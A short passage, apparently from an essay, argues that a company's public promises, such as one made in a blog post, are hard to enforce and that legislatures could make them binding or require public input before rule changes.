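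The company could still break either promise. If it had made the promise only in a blog post, participants could probably do little more than publicize the breach. A legislature could make such promises enforceable, or require companies to seek public input before changing rules that affect people who aren't their customers. Until one does, each company can decide how far to bind itself.
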